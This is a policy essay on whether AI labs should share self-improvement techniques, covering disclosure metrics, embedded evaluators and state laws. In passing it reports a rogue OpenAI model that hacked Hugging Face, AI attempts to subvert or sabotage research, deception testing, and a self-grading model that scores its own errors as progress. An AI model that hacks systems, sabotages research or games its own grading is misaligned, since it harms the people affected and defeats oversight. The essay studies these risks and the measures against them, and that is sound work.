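### What Sakana AI, DeepSeek and Meta release

Of the three companies, only Sakana AI, a Tokyo start-up that former Google researchers founded in 2023, has made recursive self-improvement its stated purpose. In June 2026 it announced a laboratory devoted to making self-improvement "a public good" that countries with modest computing power could use. It had already published several self-improvement systems. The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) keeps a collection of AI agents that rewrite their own code, and raised its score on a software engineering test by 30 percentage points. The AI Scientist takes an idea through experiments to a written paper. heise online's *AIs that program themselves* reports that the new laboratory promised to publish openly, including its negative results.

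Sakana has kept publishing since. In October it released a paper and code for a method called Multi-Agent Self-Supervision, which it summarises in *Recursive Self-Improvement through Collective Intelligence* (2026). A single model plays every member of a team that attempts research tasks. The model also looks for better ways to divide up the work and itself judges which worked best. Sakana then trains the model on the best team's work and repeats the process. After two rounds with a fairly small model, the score per token of output (roughly, per word) was 1.2 to 1.6 times the original on four research tests. Sakana warns that a model that grades itself can score its own errors as progress and then be trained on them.

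That is a complete self-improvement technique, free to anyone, but the gains come from two rounds on a small model. The Decoder's *Sakana AI bets AI that improves itself* points out that nobody has yet proved that such methods can make up for a shortage of computing power. Sakana also started from an open-weight model, so it depends on other companies' openness. It sells finished products, such as Marlin and Fugu, and works for finance and defence customers. For a company of this size, publishing a paper also advertises the business. When the AI pioneer Jürgen Schmidhuber joined as an adviser in September, the announcement ended by inviting readers to apply for jobs.

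DeepSeek gives away more valuable things. In January 2025 it released the weights of R1, a model trained to reason, with a paper explaining how it was trained. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning on maths and programming problems, and judged each attempt against the average of several attempts at the same problem. It also listed approaches that had failed, which saves other labs time. DeepSeek withheld the training data and code, but within days staff at Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, started a project to rebuild them. In December 2025, in its report on its V3.2 model, DeepSeek described an automated system that had produced more than 1,800 practice environments for training agents. Using such a system is a self-improvement technique in the sense used here.

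DeepSeek still allows almost any use of its models. Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media* reports that its licences let other companies host the models and charge for them, however much they earn. DeepSeek can afford this partly because it grew out of a hedge fund and has not had to rely on selling access. It has also lacked the servers to meet demand, and temporarily stopped taking new payments in February 2025 as a result. A company that can't serve all its customers loses less business when other companies host its models.

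DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in July 2024 why the company publishes its research. He said that secrecy gives only a temporary advantage, that the company's real protection is the know-how its team builds up, and that it loses little by publishing and earns respect that attracts talent. The argument assumes that competitors can't easily get this know-how from a paper, so the team that wrote the paper stays ahead for a while. It would be weaker if AI systems became good at turning papers into working systems.

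Meta has changed its position twice. It gave away its Llama models for years, until the poor reception of Llama 4 in 2025 forced the company to change strategy, according to Business Standard's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push*. In July 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that Meta had begun to see "glimpses of our AI systems improving themselves". At about the same time, he said Meta had to be careful about what it chose to open-source, according to Nolan (2025), *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*.

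By August 2026 Zuckerberg was arguing for openness again. *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* (Chan, 2026) describes a long essay in which he warned against letting a few companies or governments control superintelligence. He also defended distillation on the principle "that you can learn from anything you can observe", which would help Meta learn from the models ahead of its own. As safeguards, PYMNTS's *Zuckerberg’s Essay Says the Future of AI Is Personal Superintelligence* reports, Meta would give the government early access to its most powerful models so that engineers could fix security holes, and its independent directors would approve the safety criteria for releases.

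On 15 October Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open, the model's 816 billion numerical parameters. The title of its announcement, *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), claims a lead only among US open-weight models. According to Arab 48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026), Meta's own figures show the model scoring 76.4 on a coding test, compared with 85 for the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3. Meta gave the model extra safety training before release and still offers its stronger Muse Wonder models only as a paid service.

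The licence also protects Meta's business. Anyone may distil smaller models from Muse Spark Open, but a company with more than $20 million in yearly revenue, such as a large cloud provider, needs a separate agreement before it can sell access to the model. The weights also don't include Meta's research methods.

### Openness and the balance of power

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching organisation fast.ai, makes an argument for openness that doesn't depend on profit. In posts from June, quoted in Willison (2026), he criticises Anthropic, which had recently raised the idea of a worldwide pause in frontier development. Howard argues that if a lab really wants to slow recursive self-improvement, it should stop using its own best model to work on frontier AI and let everyone else use it. The other labs could then catch up, but the frontier would not advance. He says Anthropic does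 the opposite, which advances the frontier and increases Anthropic's power over everyone else. Howard himself doesn't want to slow the process down; he wants to "open it up and democratize it as much as possible".

AI would still advance under Howard's rule, although he says the frontier would stand still "by definition". A lab in second place could use the leader's model to build a better one. It would then be the leader, and would have to stop using its own best model while the next lab took a turn. No lab could use its own lead to extend that lead, as a leader does when it keeps a technique that speeds up research to itself. The rule is therefore better at preventing a concentration of power than at slowing progress. Anthropic's 14-day wait is a very small step towards it.

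Zuckerberg makes a similar point about power. Openness also has practical benefits for defenders. Business Standard reports that when a rogue OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face had to use a Chinese open-weight model to defend itself because closed models' restrictions on cybersecurity work hindered its response.

Opponents of wide release reply that nobody can undo it, because a lab can't recall downloaded weights or make readers forget a paper. A lab that isn't sure whether a technique is dangerous has a good reason to wait, since it can still publish next year. This is a strong argument, but waiting can be irreversible too. If one company used a year of secrecy to get so far ahead that nobody could catch up or hold it to account, publishing afterwards would not undo its lead.

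How widely sharing spreads power also depends on what a lab shares. Few organisations have the computing power to use a research technique fully, so publishing methods would spread power among perhaps a dozen companies and governments. To spread it further, a lab would have to release model weights or give others access to its models, and CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks* notes that even open-weight models can take a lot of computing power and expertise to run at scale.

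### Bostrom on the short run and the long run

Bostrom published his analysis when the big labs were still fairly open, and his conclusions differed by period. He thought almost any kind of openness was good in the short run. Ideas and software cost almost nothing to copy, so sharing them lets more people benefit from what already exists.

In the long run, sharing also affects companies' incentive to do research. If a law or custom forced every company to share, companies might invest less, since each would expect others to copy its discoveries. Bostrom couldn't say whether AI would then advance faster or slower, but he thought progress would probably speed up if a single lab chose to be more open than its commercial interest required.

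For the long run, he was concerned with how to make very advanced AI do what its designers intend and how to get the people who control it to use it for the common good. He thought the main danger of sharing science and code was a closer race. If everyone has the same algorithms, labs differ only in computing power and data, and more of them end up near the front.

A leader in a close race finds it hard to be careful. In Bostrom's example, a lab has a working system but needs six more months to make it safe. If a less careful competitor is three months behind, the lab loses its lead by doing that work. It also loses its lead if the safe version runs much more slowly than the unsafe one. Dario Amodei estimates that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which suggests that the race is already about this close, even with labs' current secrecy.

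A close race also has the advantage that a small group is less likely to end up controlling the technology. But Bostrom also worried about a world with many independent owners of powerful technology. If engineering a destructive organism became cheap while defending against one remained expensive, a release would become more likely as more people gained the means.

He came to a separate judgement about each kind of information:

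| What a lab is open about | Main long-run benefit | Main long-run danger |
|---|---|---|
| Science and source code | A small group is less likely to monopolise AI | A closer race, in which the leader can't afford to pause |
| Safety methods | Outsiders find mistakes and other labs use the methods | The methods may reveal other secrets |
| Capabilities and expected progress | Governments and the public can prepare | Competitors may race harder |
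| Goals, plans and governance | Labs trust each other more and feel less pressure to cut corners | None that Bostrom stresses |

Bostrom suggested that a lab could be open while advanced AI is far off, since its discoveries would spread before the critical period anyway, and close later. OpenAI went on to do something similar. But Bostrom recognized that if a lab can stop sharing whenever it likes, its openness today doesn't guarantee that it will share the benefits of advanced AI.

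Bostrom's case against sharing science and code is stronger for self-improvement techniques than for AI research in general. He gave little weight to the possibility that openness speeds up AI, because he expected a bit more openness to have only a modest effect. That is reasonable for an ordinary research paper, but a technique that doubles the pace of research could, once published, speed up every lab with the computing power to use it. Publication would then produce the close race he feared and leave less time to prepare.

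### Sharing with some people but not others

Labs could share safety methods with competitors while keeping capability methods secret, which is roughly what Bostrom recommends. A lab that tells competitors how to detect a deceptive model gives up little commercially, and it benefits if they avoid a disaster that would lead to regulation of the whole industry. Labs already share some safety work. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for dangerous behaviour and published the results. The same year, members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, agreed to exchange information about threats and vulnerabilities.

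Safety methods are sometimes hard to tell apart from methods that make AI more capable. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train AI systems on people's judgements of which behaviour was better. They meant it as safety research, and it later became one of the main methods for turning language models into commercial chatbots. An AI system that finds flaws in other models could likewise help a lab make its models both safer and more capable. Labs can reasonably share such tools, but they should expect some capability to spread with them.

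A lab could also share a capability method with a partner under contract, in return for money, computing power or another technique. The closest public example is the agreement that OpenAI and Microsoft announced in October 2025. It gave Microsoft rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until an expert panel confirmed that OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence, whichever came first. But Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor and a major supplier of its computing power, so they had unusually good reasons to cooperate. No two leading rivals have announced a similar exchange.

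Such a deal is hard to make because, as the economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962, a buyer can't judge what an idea is worth without learning it, and then no longer needs to pay for it. Contracts help, but they are hard to enforce for the same reason as patents on training methods. Each additional partner also makes a leak more likely. Bostrom suggests that competitors could own shares in each other, run joint research ventures or promise to cooperate, so that each would benefit if another succeeded. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing and help if a safety-conscious project with compatible values came close to building artificial general intelligence first.

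### Why leaders and followers choose differently

Two labs that agree on all the facts, and are equally generous and cautious, can still choose opposite policies because one has more sales to lose. Suppose, with invented numbers, that publishing a technique is worth $100 million to either lab through easier hiring and improvements from outsiders, but costs it 5 percent of its sales as competitors catch up. A leader with sales of $20 billion would lose $1 billion, so it keeps the technique secret, while a follower with sales of $200 million would lose $10 million, so it publishes.

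The follower would instead keep the technique secret if it were good enough to put the follower in the lead. If the follower expected secrecy to win it a tenth of the leader's sales, publishing would cost it $2 billion. Followers are therefore likely to publish many useful techniques but keep the few most important ones secret.

This applies mainly to followers that could exploit such a discovery themselves. Meta plans to spend as much as $145 billion on AI infrastructure this year, so it could use a powerful technique at once. Its current openness is therefore weak evidence of what it would do with one. Sakana couldn't itself use a technique that needed enormous computing power, but it could publish the technique and take the credit, or sell it privately to a company with the data centres to run it.

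## Can a lab show how fast it is moving without revealing its methods?

A lab can announce how fast its models are improving without explaining how it improves them. But the more thoroughly outsiders want to test the claim, the more of the method they need to see. Suppose a lab announces that reaching a given test score now takes half as much training compute as it did a year ago. The public learns something about the pace, and rivals learn only that such a gain is possible. Outsiders will then ask whether the compute needed will halve again next year, which depends on where the gain came from. If the lab answers that most of it came from practice tasks written by AI, rivals learn which technique to invest in.

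Anthropic argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that showing it requires direct evidence from inside the companies. But Sarma and colleagues found no systematic reporting by frontier labs on how much of their research AI does, how much computing power AI-directed experiments use, or how much of the improvement in models comes from AI's ideas.

### What each kind of figure gives away

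A lab reveals the least about its methods when it publishes the share of its work that AI does. Anthropic's claim that Claude writes more than 80 percent of the company's code is almost useless to a rival. The public can't learn much from it about Anthropic's speed either, because people now can't review the code as fast as Claude produces it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

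Comparing agent effort with human effort reveals slightly more, mainly about a lab's budget and working habits. Test scores for unreleased models reveal how far ahead a lab is and what it may sell next, but still not its methods. These scores can be important evidence of its pace. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model gave an acceleration of 1.7 times, and that METR's later estimate was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. Mowshowitz adds in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who saw only the public models could reasonably conclude that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same.

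The sources of a lab's efficiency gains are much more sensitive than their total size, and experiment designs are almost instructions for reproducing the work. But an evaluator may need both kinds of information to tell whether an AI system had the important idea or only ran the tests for a person who did.

### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), released on 6 September, contains the most detailed figures that a lab has chosen to publish about its own automation. By mid-August, the median researcher by coding-agent use was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at customer prices, and the researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000 worth. Across the research organisation, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour, up from less than one before June.

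eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that 3.1 workdays means 24.8 hours of running time, spread over many agents at once, and not three days' worth of human research. An agent that spends an afternoon on a dead end counts for as much as one that solves the problem. A faster model that did the same work in half the time would actually halve the figure.

OpenAI is fairly open about these limits. A human had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours, and very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but OpenAI's computing power had also grown. The company also counts managers and infrastructure engineers as researchers.

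Even these coarse figures give rivals a clue. Spending per researcher climbed steeply from late July, and Willison (2026) guessed that this was when staff got the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. A lab could obscure such clues by publishing quarterly averages, but the public would then learn of sudden changes later.

Some of what OpenAI published is useful to policymakers and reveals none of its methods. In August the company restricted work on Astra for security reasons, and the computing power going to models of that class fell by 59.2 percent in a week. Researchers moved to other models, which offset about 85 percent of the drop. This matters to anyone who hopes to slow a lab down by restricting its best model.

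OpenAI wants the law to require it and its competitors to publicly track their progress towards RSI. Such a law would remove much of the commercial disadvantage of being open, because each lab would also see its rivals' figures.

In November, OpenAI released internal test scores of a kind that labs usually guard. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the scores, which measure how well the company's models predict text after pretraining, the long first stage of training. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, conceded that releasing them shows competitors more clearly where the company stands, but he thought the need for shared safety measures mattered more.

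Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, and OpenAI reports its logarithm, so lower is better. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* gives scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent milestone. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability the models gave the correct next token rose from 37 percent to 40 percent and then 47 percent. Pachocki proposes that labs agree on a limit on such a score and go past it only after meeting a concrete safety condition.

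Perplexity misses much of a lab's progress. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that it barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, because nearly all of OpenAI's progress came from later stages of training. Scores from different labs are also hard to compare, because a lab whose software splits text into longer tokens will get a worse score per token from an equally good model. Scoring per character would fix that, but the labs would still need a common test text that none of them had trained on. OpenAI used a snapshot of its own code, which it could hardly share with a competitor like Anthropic. An independent evaluator could keep a secret text and run the test at every lab.

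### Fourteen proposed measures

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose fourteen measures because no single one is enough. Some track how much AI research AI systems do and how fast AI is progressing. Others track the "oversight gap", the difference between how much checking the research needs and how much it gets. They also judge how sensitive each measure would be to disclose.

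| Sensitivity | Measures |
|---|---|
| Low | Scores on tests of AI research skill; staff surveys about AI use and productivity |
| Low to moderate | Trials comparing people, AI and mixed teams; tests of whether a lab would catch an AI told to sabotage its research; tests for misaligned behaviour; the yearly fall in compute needed for a given score; how researchers spend their time |
| Moderate | Computing's share of research spending |
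| Moderate to high | Defects in AI's work; real attempts by AI to subvert research; the number of researchers and the spread of their performance; which actions AI may take without approval |
| High | AI's part in major decisions; how the lab divides its computing power between uses |

The measures that are easiest to publish are often the weakest evidence. A lab gives up almost nothing by disclosing staff surveys, but people are bad at estimating how much faster AI makes them. AI's part in major decisions would be much better evidence of how close a lab is to strict RSI, but disclosing it would also expose the lab's strategy. Two exceptions are the yearly fall in compute and computing's share of spending, which are both fairly informative and don't identify a technique.

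A lab could also publish only part of a sensitive measure. Chan and colleagues want to know how labs divide their computing power, because a shift towards running agents internally would suggest more automation. A full breakdown would reveal the lab's total resources to rivals, but the ratio of internal use to customer use would show the shift without revealing the total.

Chan and colleagues recommend that labs report the more sensitive measures confidentially to governments, which could publish industry averages. Averages protect a lab poorly when few labs report. If only three do, each can use its own figure to work out the combined total of the other two.

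The measures share some weaknesses. Most of them record automation that has already happened. Research may also speed up very unevenly as automation increases. A lab could automate nearly everything and still wait for people to choose research directions. If AI then took over that last job, research could speed up dramatically while the measures barely changed. Companies would also collect most of the data themselves, so one that feared regulation could understate how much it had automated.

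### METR's review of an earlier risk report

METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report shows what can go wrong when a company interprets its own data. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR agreed with the conclusion but thought the report's evidence was inadequate.

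Part of the evidence was a staff survey about how people used the model. METR thought the survey gave little information about the overall risk, because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and the framing was poor. METR's own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

The bigger problem was Anthropic's reasoning, which focused on full automation and did not account for the possibility that AI could substantially speed up AI research well before that point. The pace of research could double even if full automation were still years away, which is roughly what METR later found at Anthropic in November.

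METR accepted the conclusion because of evidence from elsewhere. Its own tests indicated that the model couldn't do research and development in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating any of those fields. The lack of public reports counted as evidence only because Anthropic had released Opus 4.6. An unreleased model has no outside users to notice what it can do.

METR also had unpublished material. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists some that METR still had from a previous review, including five passages missing from a published report and answers to more than two dozen questions. Still, several of METR's main criticisms, such as the gap in the argument, were about the reasoning, not any secret technique. So a lab can let outsiders check much of its reasoning at little commercial cost.

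### Evaluators inside the labs

An embedded evaluator works inside a lab, sees confidential evidence and publishes conclusions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) presents this as the way for labs to be accountable for information too sensitive to publish, such as details of compute and training. The worry is that the lab controls the evaluator's access.

In October Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and about the same access as its own risk assessment teams. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that they can't access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR may publicly challenge a redaction without revealing what it covers. Other evaluators get less access, and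 those in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

These terms came out of an argument. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* carries a Reuters report, citing two unnamed people, that as late as 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The labs worried that evaluators might carry secrets to competitors. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators work, and barring anyone embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

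A ban on working at two labs at once would protect secrets, but a team that has seen only one lab can't easily tell whether that lab's pace or precautions are unusual. A waiting period between labs would have a similar effect, so an evaluator may need separate teams that compare conclusions but not raw evidence.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, tests AI models for deceptive behaviour and is sending a team of six for four months. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms of Apollo's agreement. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo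 establishes it independently, though it can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. The agreements also focus on alignment and safeguards, so they may well reveal dangerous behaviour, but they aren't designed to measure how much faster OpenAI's research is going.

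Employees who talk to evaluators need protection too. In October OpenAI fired three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to a CNBC story reprinted by Formosa Deportiva as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. One of the two says his former colleagues are now afraid to speak. If so, evaluators will learn less from them, whatever the reason for the firings.

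The way evaluators are funded is another weak point. Anthropic pays the consulting company Accenture to evaluate it, and Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better. The two companies also run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* mentions an open letter in which evaluators argue that nobody with other significant business with a lab should assess it. METR is more credible because it refuses payment, but few organisations could do this work at scale unpaid.

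### What the law requires

Confidential reports to government are the remaining option, and California already requires some. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It places the heaviest duties on developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and earn more than $500 million a year. Each must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how it manages "catastrophic risk resulting from the internal use of its frontier models" (quoted in Chan et al.), so the law covers even models that the company never sells.

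The developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of that risk, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it sets. The public can't obtain these summaries through a records request. A developer may redact the documents it publishes to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

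New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments this year brought it close to California's law, and both laws require developers to publish a framework but let them redact trade secrets. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California gives them 15 days for most incidents. The New York law also sets up an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers.

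The European Union's AI Act is weaker on internal use, because it mostly regulates models that a company puts on the market and exempts research before that point. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the Act. A signatory must report to the EU's AI Office on each of its most capable models when it puts the model on the market. The report must cover how the company has used the model and expects to use it, including to develop other models. A company that never offers a model in Europe doesn't have to report on it. Signatories need to publish only summaries, and only where these help to assess or reduce serious risks. They can leave out sensitive commercial information, and the Act requires officials to protect any trade secrets they receive.

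None of these rules requires a lab to report how much AI speeds up its research. A company could double its pace of research and still comply with California's law by describing its approach to risk in general terms, without giving the state a figure. The trade-secret exemptions are reasonable, but they leave officials dependent on the company's own summaries. Officials would learn more from a short list of required numbers, such as the yearly fall in compute and the split between internal and customer use, than from a longer framework.

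A lab can't end government reporting by declining to renew a contract, as it can with embedded evaluators. But an emergency services office that receives a quarterly summary will struggle to spot a weak argument of the kind METR found, because it lacks the expertise. The two work better together, with evaluators who have a legal right to examine the evidence and officials who have the power to act on what the evaluators find.

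### Hidden danger and concentrated power

AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) argued that dangerous abilities, such as hacking or designing biological weapons, appear first in models inside labs, where the public, policymakers and auditors cannot see them. Eleven months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests of the finished model could not have caught the break-in, because it happened much earlier in development.

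Secret progress may also concentrate power. Chan and colleagues warn that if AI replaces most researchers, a handful of people who face few checks could make the decisions about dangerous abilities. Today a lab's leaders need hundreds of skilled employees, who can object, resign or go to the press, but if they needed only a few dozen, they could more easily ignore their employees' objections.

The usual reply is that confidential inspection deals with much of this without giving anything to rivals or criminals. That reply is quite strong for hidden dangers, because an inspector who can read training records and test unfinished models can find things that no public benchmark would show. Mowshowitz also reports that METR's work at Anthropic, despite the redactions, led many people to expect faster progress, and that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

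Inspections still have to keep up with the lab. If a lab doubles its pace, a three-month gap between reports covers six months of progress at the old rate. Inspectors would need continuous access, or a rule requiring the lab to tell them before it starts using a much more capable model internally. They would also need someone who can act on a bad result. At present, an evaluator that finds a serious danger can publish a warning but can't order the lab to stop.

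The reply is weaker on power. Inspectors could catch some abuses, such as executives secretly training a model to put their personal interests first. But a company can gain enormous power legally by using its best model to build a better one before anyone else can. An inspector would find nothing wrong and could only report that the company's lead was growing. Confidential reports to government might make the problem worse by giving a few officials knowledge that legislators, courts and voters lack. Sending the same reports to a legislative committee that includes the opposition would reduce that risk.

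To stop its lead from growing, the leading lab would have to share some access to its models. A government could impose a milder version of Jeremy Howard's rule, letting a lab keep using its best model for research only if researchers at rival labs could use it on similar terms. That would remove much of the advantage of a secret model while keeping the methods behind it private. It would also speed up the labs that are behind, and officials would have to check that rivals got a version as good as the lab's own.

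## How would the techniques get out anyway?

If AI resembles other industries, a lab that shares nothing on purpose should still expect its rivals to learn much of what it knows within a year or two. Edwin Mansfield's *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985) surveyed 100 American firms in 13 industries about how soon competitors found out about their work. Rivals typically knew of a decision to develop a major new product or process within 12 to 18 months, and knew in detail how a new one worked within about a year. Processes leaked more slowly than products because a firm can use a process out of its rivals' sight. Information spread when engineers changed jobs, talked to friends at other firms or went to conferences, when suppliers and customers passed it on, and when rivals took products apart.

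Even an imitator who knows how a product works needs time and money to copy it. In a 1981 study of 48 new products, Mansfield and two colleagues found that imitators spent about 65 percent as much as the innovator and took about 70 percent as long. These figures are decades-old estimates by executives, so they are only a rough guide to AI. But all the routes Mansfield described by which techniques get out exist in AI too, along with some that manufacturers in the 1980s didn't face.

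| Channel | What escapes | Who can receive it | How quickly | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent rediscovery | Nothing; a rival finds the same idea | Labs working on the same problem | Months | Lack of people or computing power |
| Inference from a product | The news that something works, and hints of how | Anyone who studies the product | Days to months | Hiding reasoning and technical details |
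| Staff changing employer | Ideas and tacit knowledge | Rival labs and start-ups | Days for an idea, about a year for a working model | Pay, shares, waiting periods |
| Papers and talks | Ideas, sometimes a full recipe | Everyone | At once | Internal review, embargoes |
| Distillation | A model's behaviour, and training data | Companies that can train models | Days to start, months to finish | Account checks, withholding the model |
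| Contractors | Data recipes, passwords | Other clients, or whoever finds the file | At once | Dividing work between suppliers |
| Insider theft | Recipes, code, possibly weights | The thief's next employer or own company | Copying is quick, use is slow | Access limits, monitoring |
| State espionage | Potentially everything | A government and companies it favours | Unknown | Isolated networks, vetting of staff |

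### Finding the same idea

Scientists often make the same discovery independently. The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas had listed 148 examples by 1922. This happens because people in a field start from the same published results and get stuck on the same problems, as the frontier labs do.

Training models to reason is a good recent example. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI hid the full reasoning and most details of the training, but it said it had used reinforcement learning and published a graph showing that accuracy rose with the time the model spent thinking. Ten weeks later DeepSeek showed a preview of a similar model, and in January 2025 it released R1 and explained the method. Mark Chen, one of OpenAI's research leaders, wrote that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core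 ideas behind o1.

DeepSeek had some help, though, because o1 had shown that the approach worked. Suppose a lab has ten plausible research directions, only one of which works, and each takes a month to test. On average, the lab will need five and a half months to find the right one. If a competitor's product reveals which one it is, the lab needs only one month, saving more than four fifths of the time even if the competitor publishes no code.

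Outsiders can sometimes learn more than that from a product. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues worked out the secret internal width of two older OpenAI models for less than $20 in usage fees. They warned the affected companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their services to block the attack. A model's width is a small secret, however, and nobody has shown that outsiders can recover a training method this way.

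A technique that a lab uses only internally is better hidden, because customers see only that better models arrive sooner. But automated research probably makes rediscovery more common. AlphaEvolve has models propose changes and scores the results with a test. Two labs that do this with similar models and the same test will often find the same improvements. An improvement that is easy to score is also easy to copy from a rumour, because a rival that hears a vague description can have its agents try twenty versions overnight.

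### People who move and people who talk

Employees who join a competitor take everything they remember, including their tacit knowledge. Anthropic began this way. Its founders left OpenAI around the end of 2020, and several had worked on GPT-3, the language model OpenAI had announced that May. By December 2021, about a year after leaving, this experienced team with rich investors was publishing research on its own model with 52 billion parameters.

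California, where most American frontier labs are based, has refused since 1872 to enforce most contracts that stop people from working for a competitor. British law allows more of these contracts. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind was making some of its departing staff in Britain wait up to a year before joining a rival. A year's wait makes an employee's knowledge of current experiments much less valuable, but doesn't affect her general skill.

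A lab can sue if an employee passes on its secrets, but it has to prove that this happened. In September 2025 xAI sued OpenAI, claiming that former employees had taken confidential information. The later version of the suit focused on Xuechen Li, an engineer who gave OpenAI a presentation while it was recruiting him, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Suffers Second Court Blow In A Month*. xAI alleged that OpenAI was behind in reinforcement learning and wanted to learn what Li knew. The judge found that xAI had not shown that Li disclosed any secrets in the presentation or that OpenAI had induced him to take them. Reuters' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* reports that she dismissed the case for good on 15 June 2026. OpenAI says that Li never worked there and that it never obtained any xAI secrets.

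The case therefore shows how little the law protects against a leak, though it doesn't document one. The judge considered it routine to ask applicants about their previous work, and said a different ruling could expose employers to liability whenever they asked. An applicant can answer honestly, hand over no files, and still tell the interviewers which direction is worth trying.

Suppliers can also disclose what a lab keeps secret, even if the lab reviews all of its own papers. OpenAI kept the size of GPT-4 secret, but in March 2024 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told a conference audience that OpenAI's latest model had about 1.8 trillion parameters. OpenAI has never confirmed the number.

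### What GPT-3's imitators lacked

OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size, its design and the mix of text used to train it, but OpenAI kept the weights private. Competitors therefore knew most of the method. In 2022, Ben Cottier, then at the research organisation Rethink Priorities, studied what they did with it. He looked in detail at nine models, and counted a model as similar to GPT-3 if its developers had trained it to predict text with at least 10²³ computing operations, about a third of what GPT-3 took.

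Cottier concluded that a shortage of computing power had held the imitators back most, followed by a shortage of people with the right engineering skills. Two of the projects he included seem to have tried to match GPT-3 and failed. One was PanGu-α, which the Chinese company Huawei helped build. The other was GPT-NeoX-20B, from EleutherAI, a research collective that had set out to replicate GPT-3. GPT-NeoX-20B has 20 billion parameters, while GPT-3 has 175 billion.

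Meta had money, chips and skilled staff, and released a close copy of GPT-3, called OPT-175B, in May 2022, two years after the GPT-3 paper. It also published the logbook of the training run, which shows unusually clearly what tacit knowledge such a run requires. The run used 992 GPUs and lasted about two months. Hardware failures caused at least 35 manual restarts, and the team replaced more than 100 machines. Training became unstable several times, and the engineers had to decide whether to change a setting or go back to an earlier copy of the model. The GPT-3 paper didn't explain how to make these decisions, but someone who had been through it before could have told them quickly.

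This history suggests that a published or stolen recipe is of little use to anyone without a data centre. It is a weaker guide to how today's large competitors would fare, because the software for training across many chips is now free and much better, and companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba have years of practice. The obstacles that held back a volunteer group in 2021 would still hold back a criminal group, but they would delay a rival lab by perhaps a few weeks.

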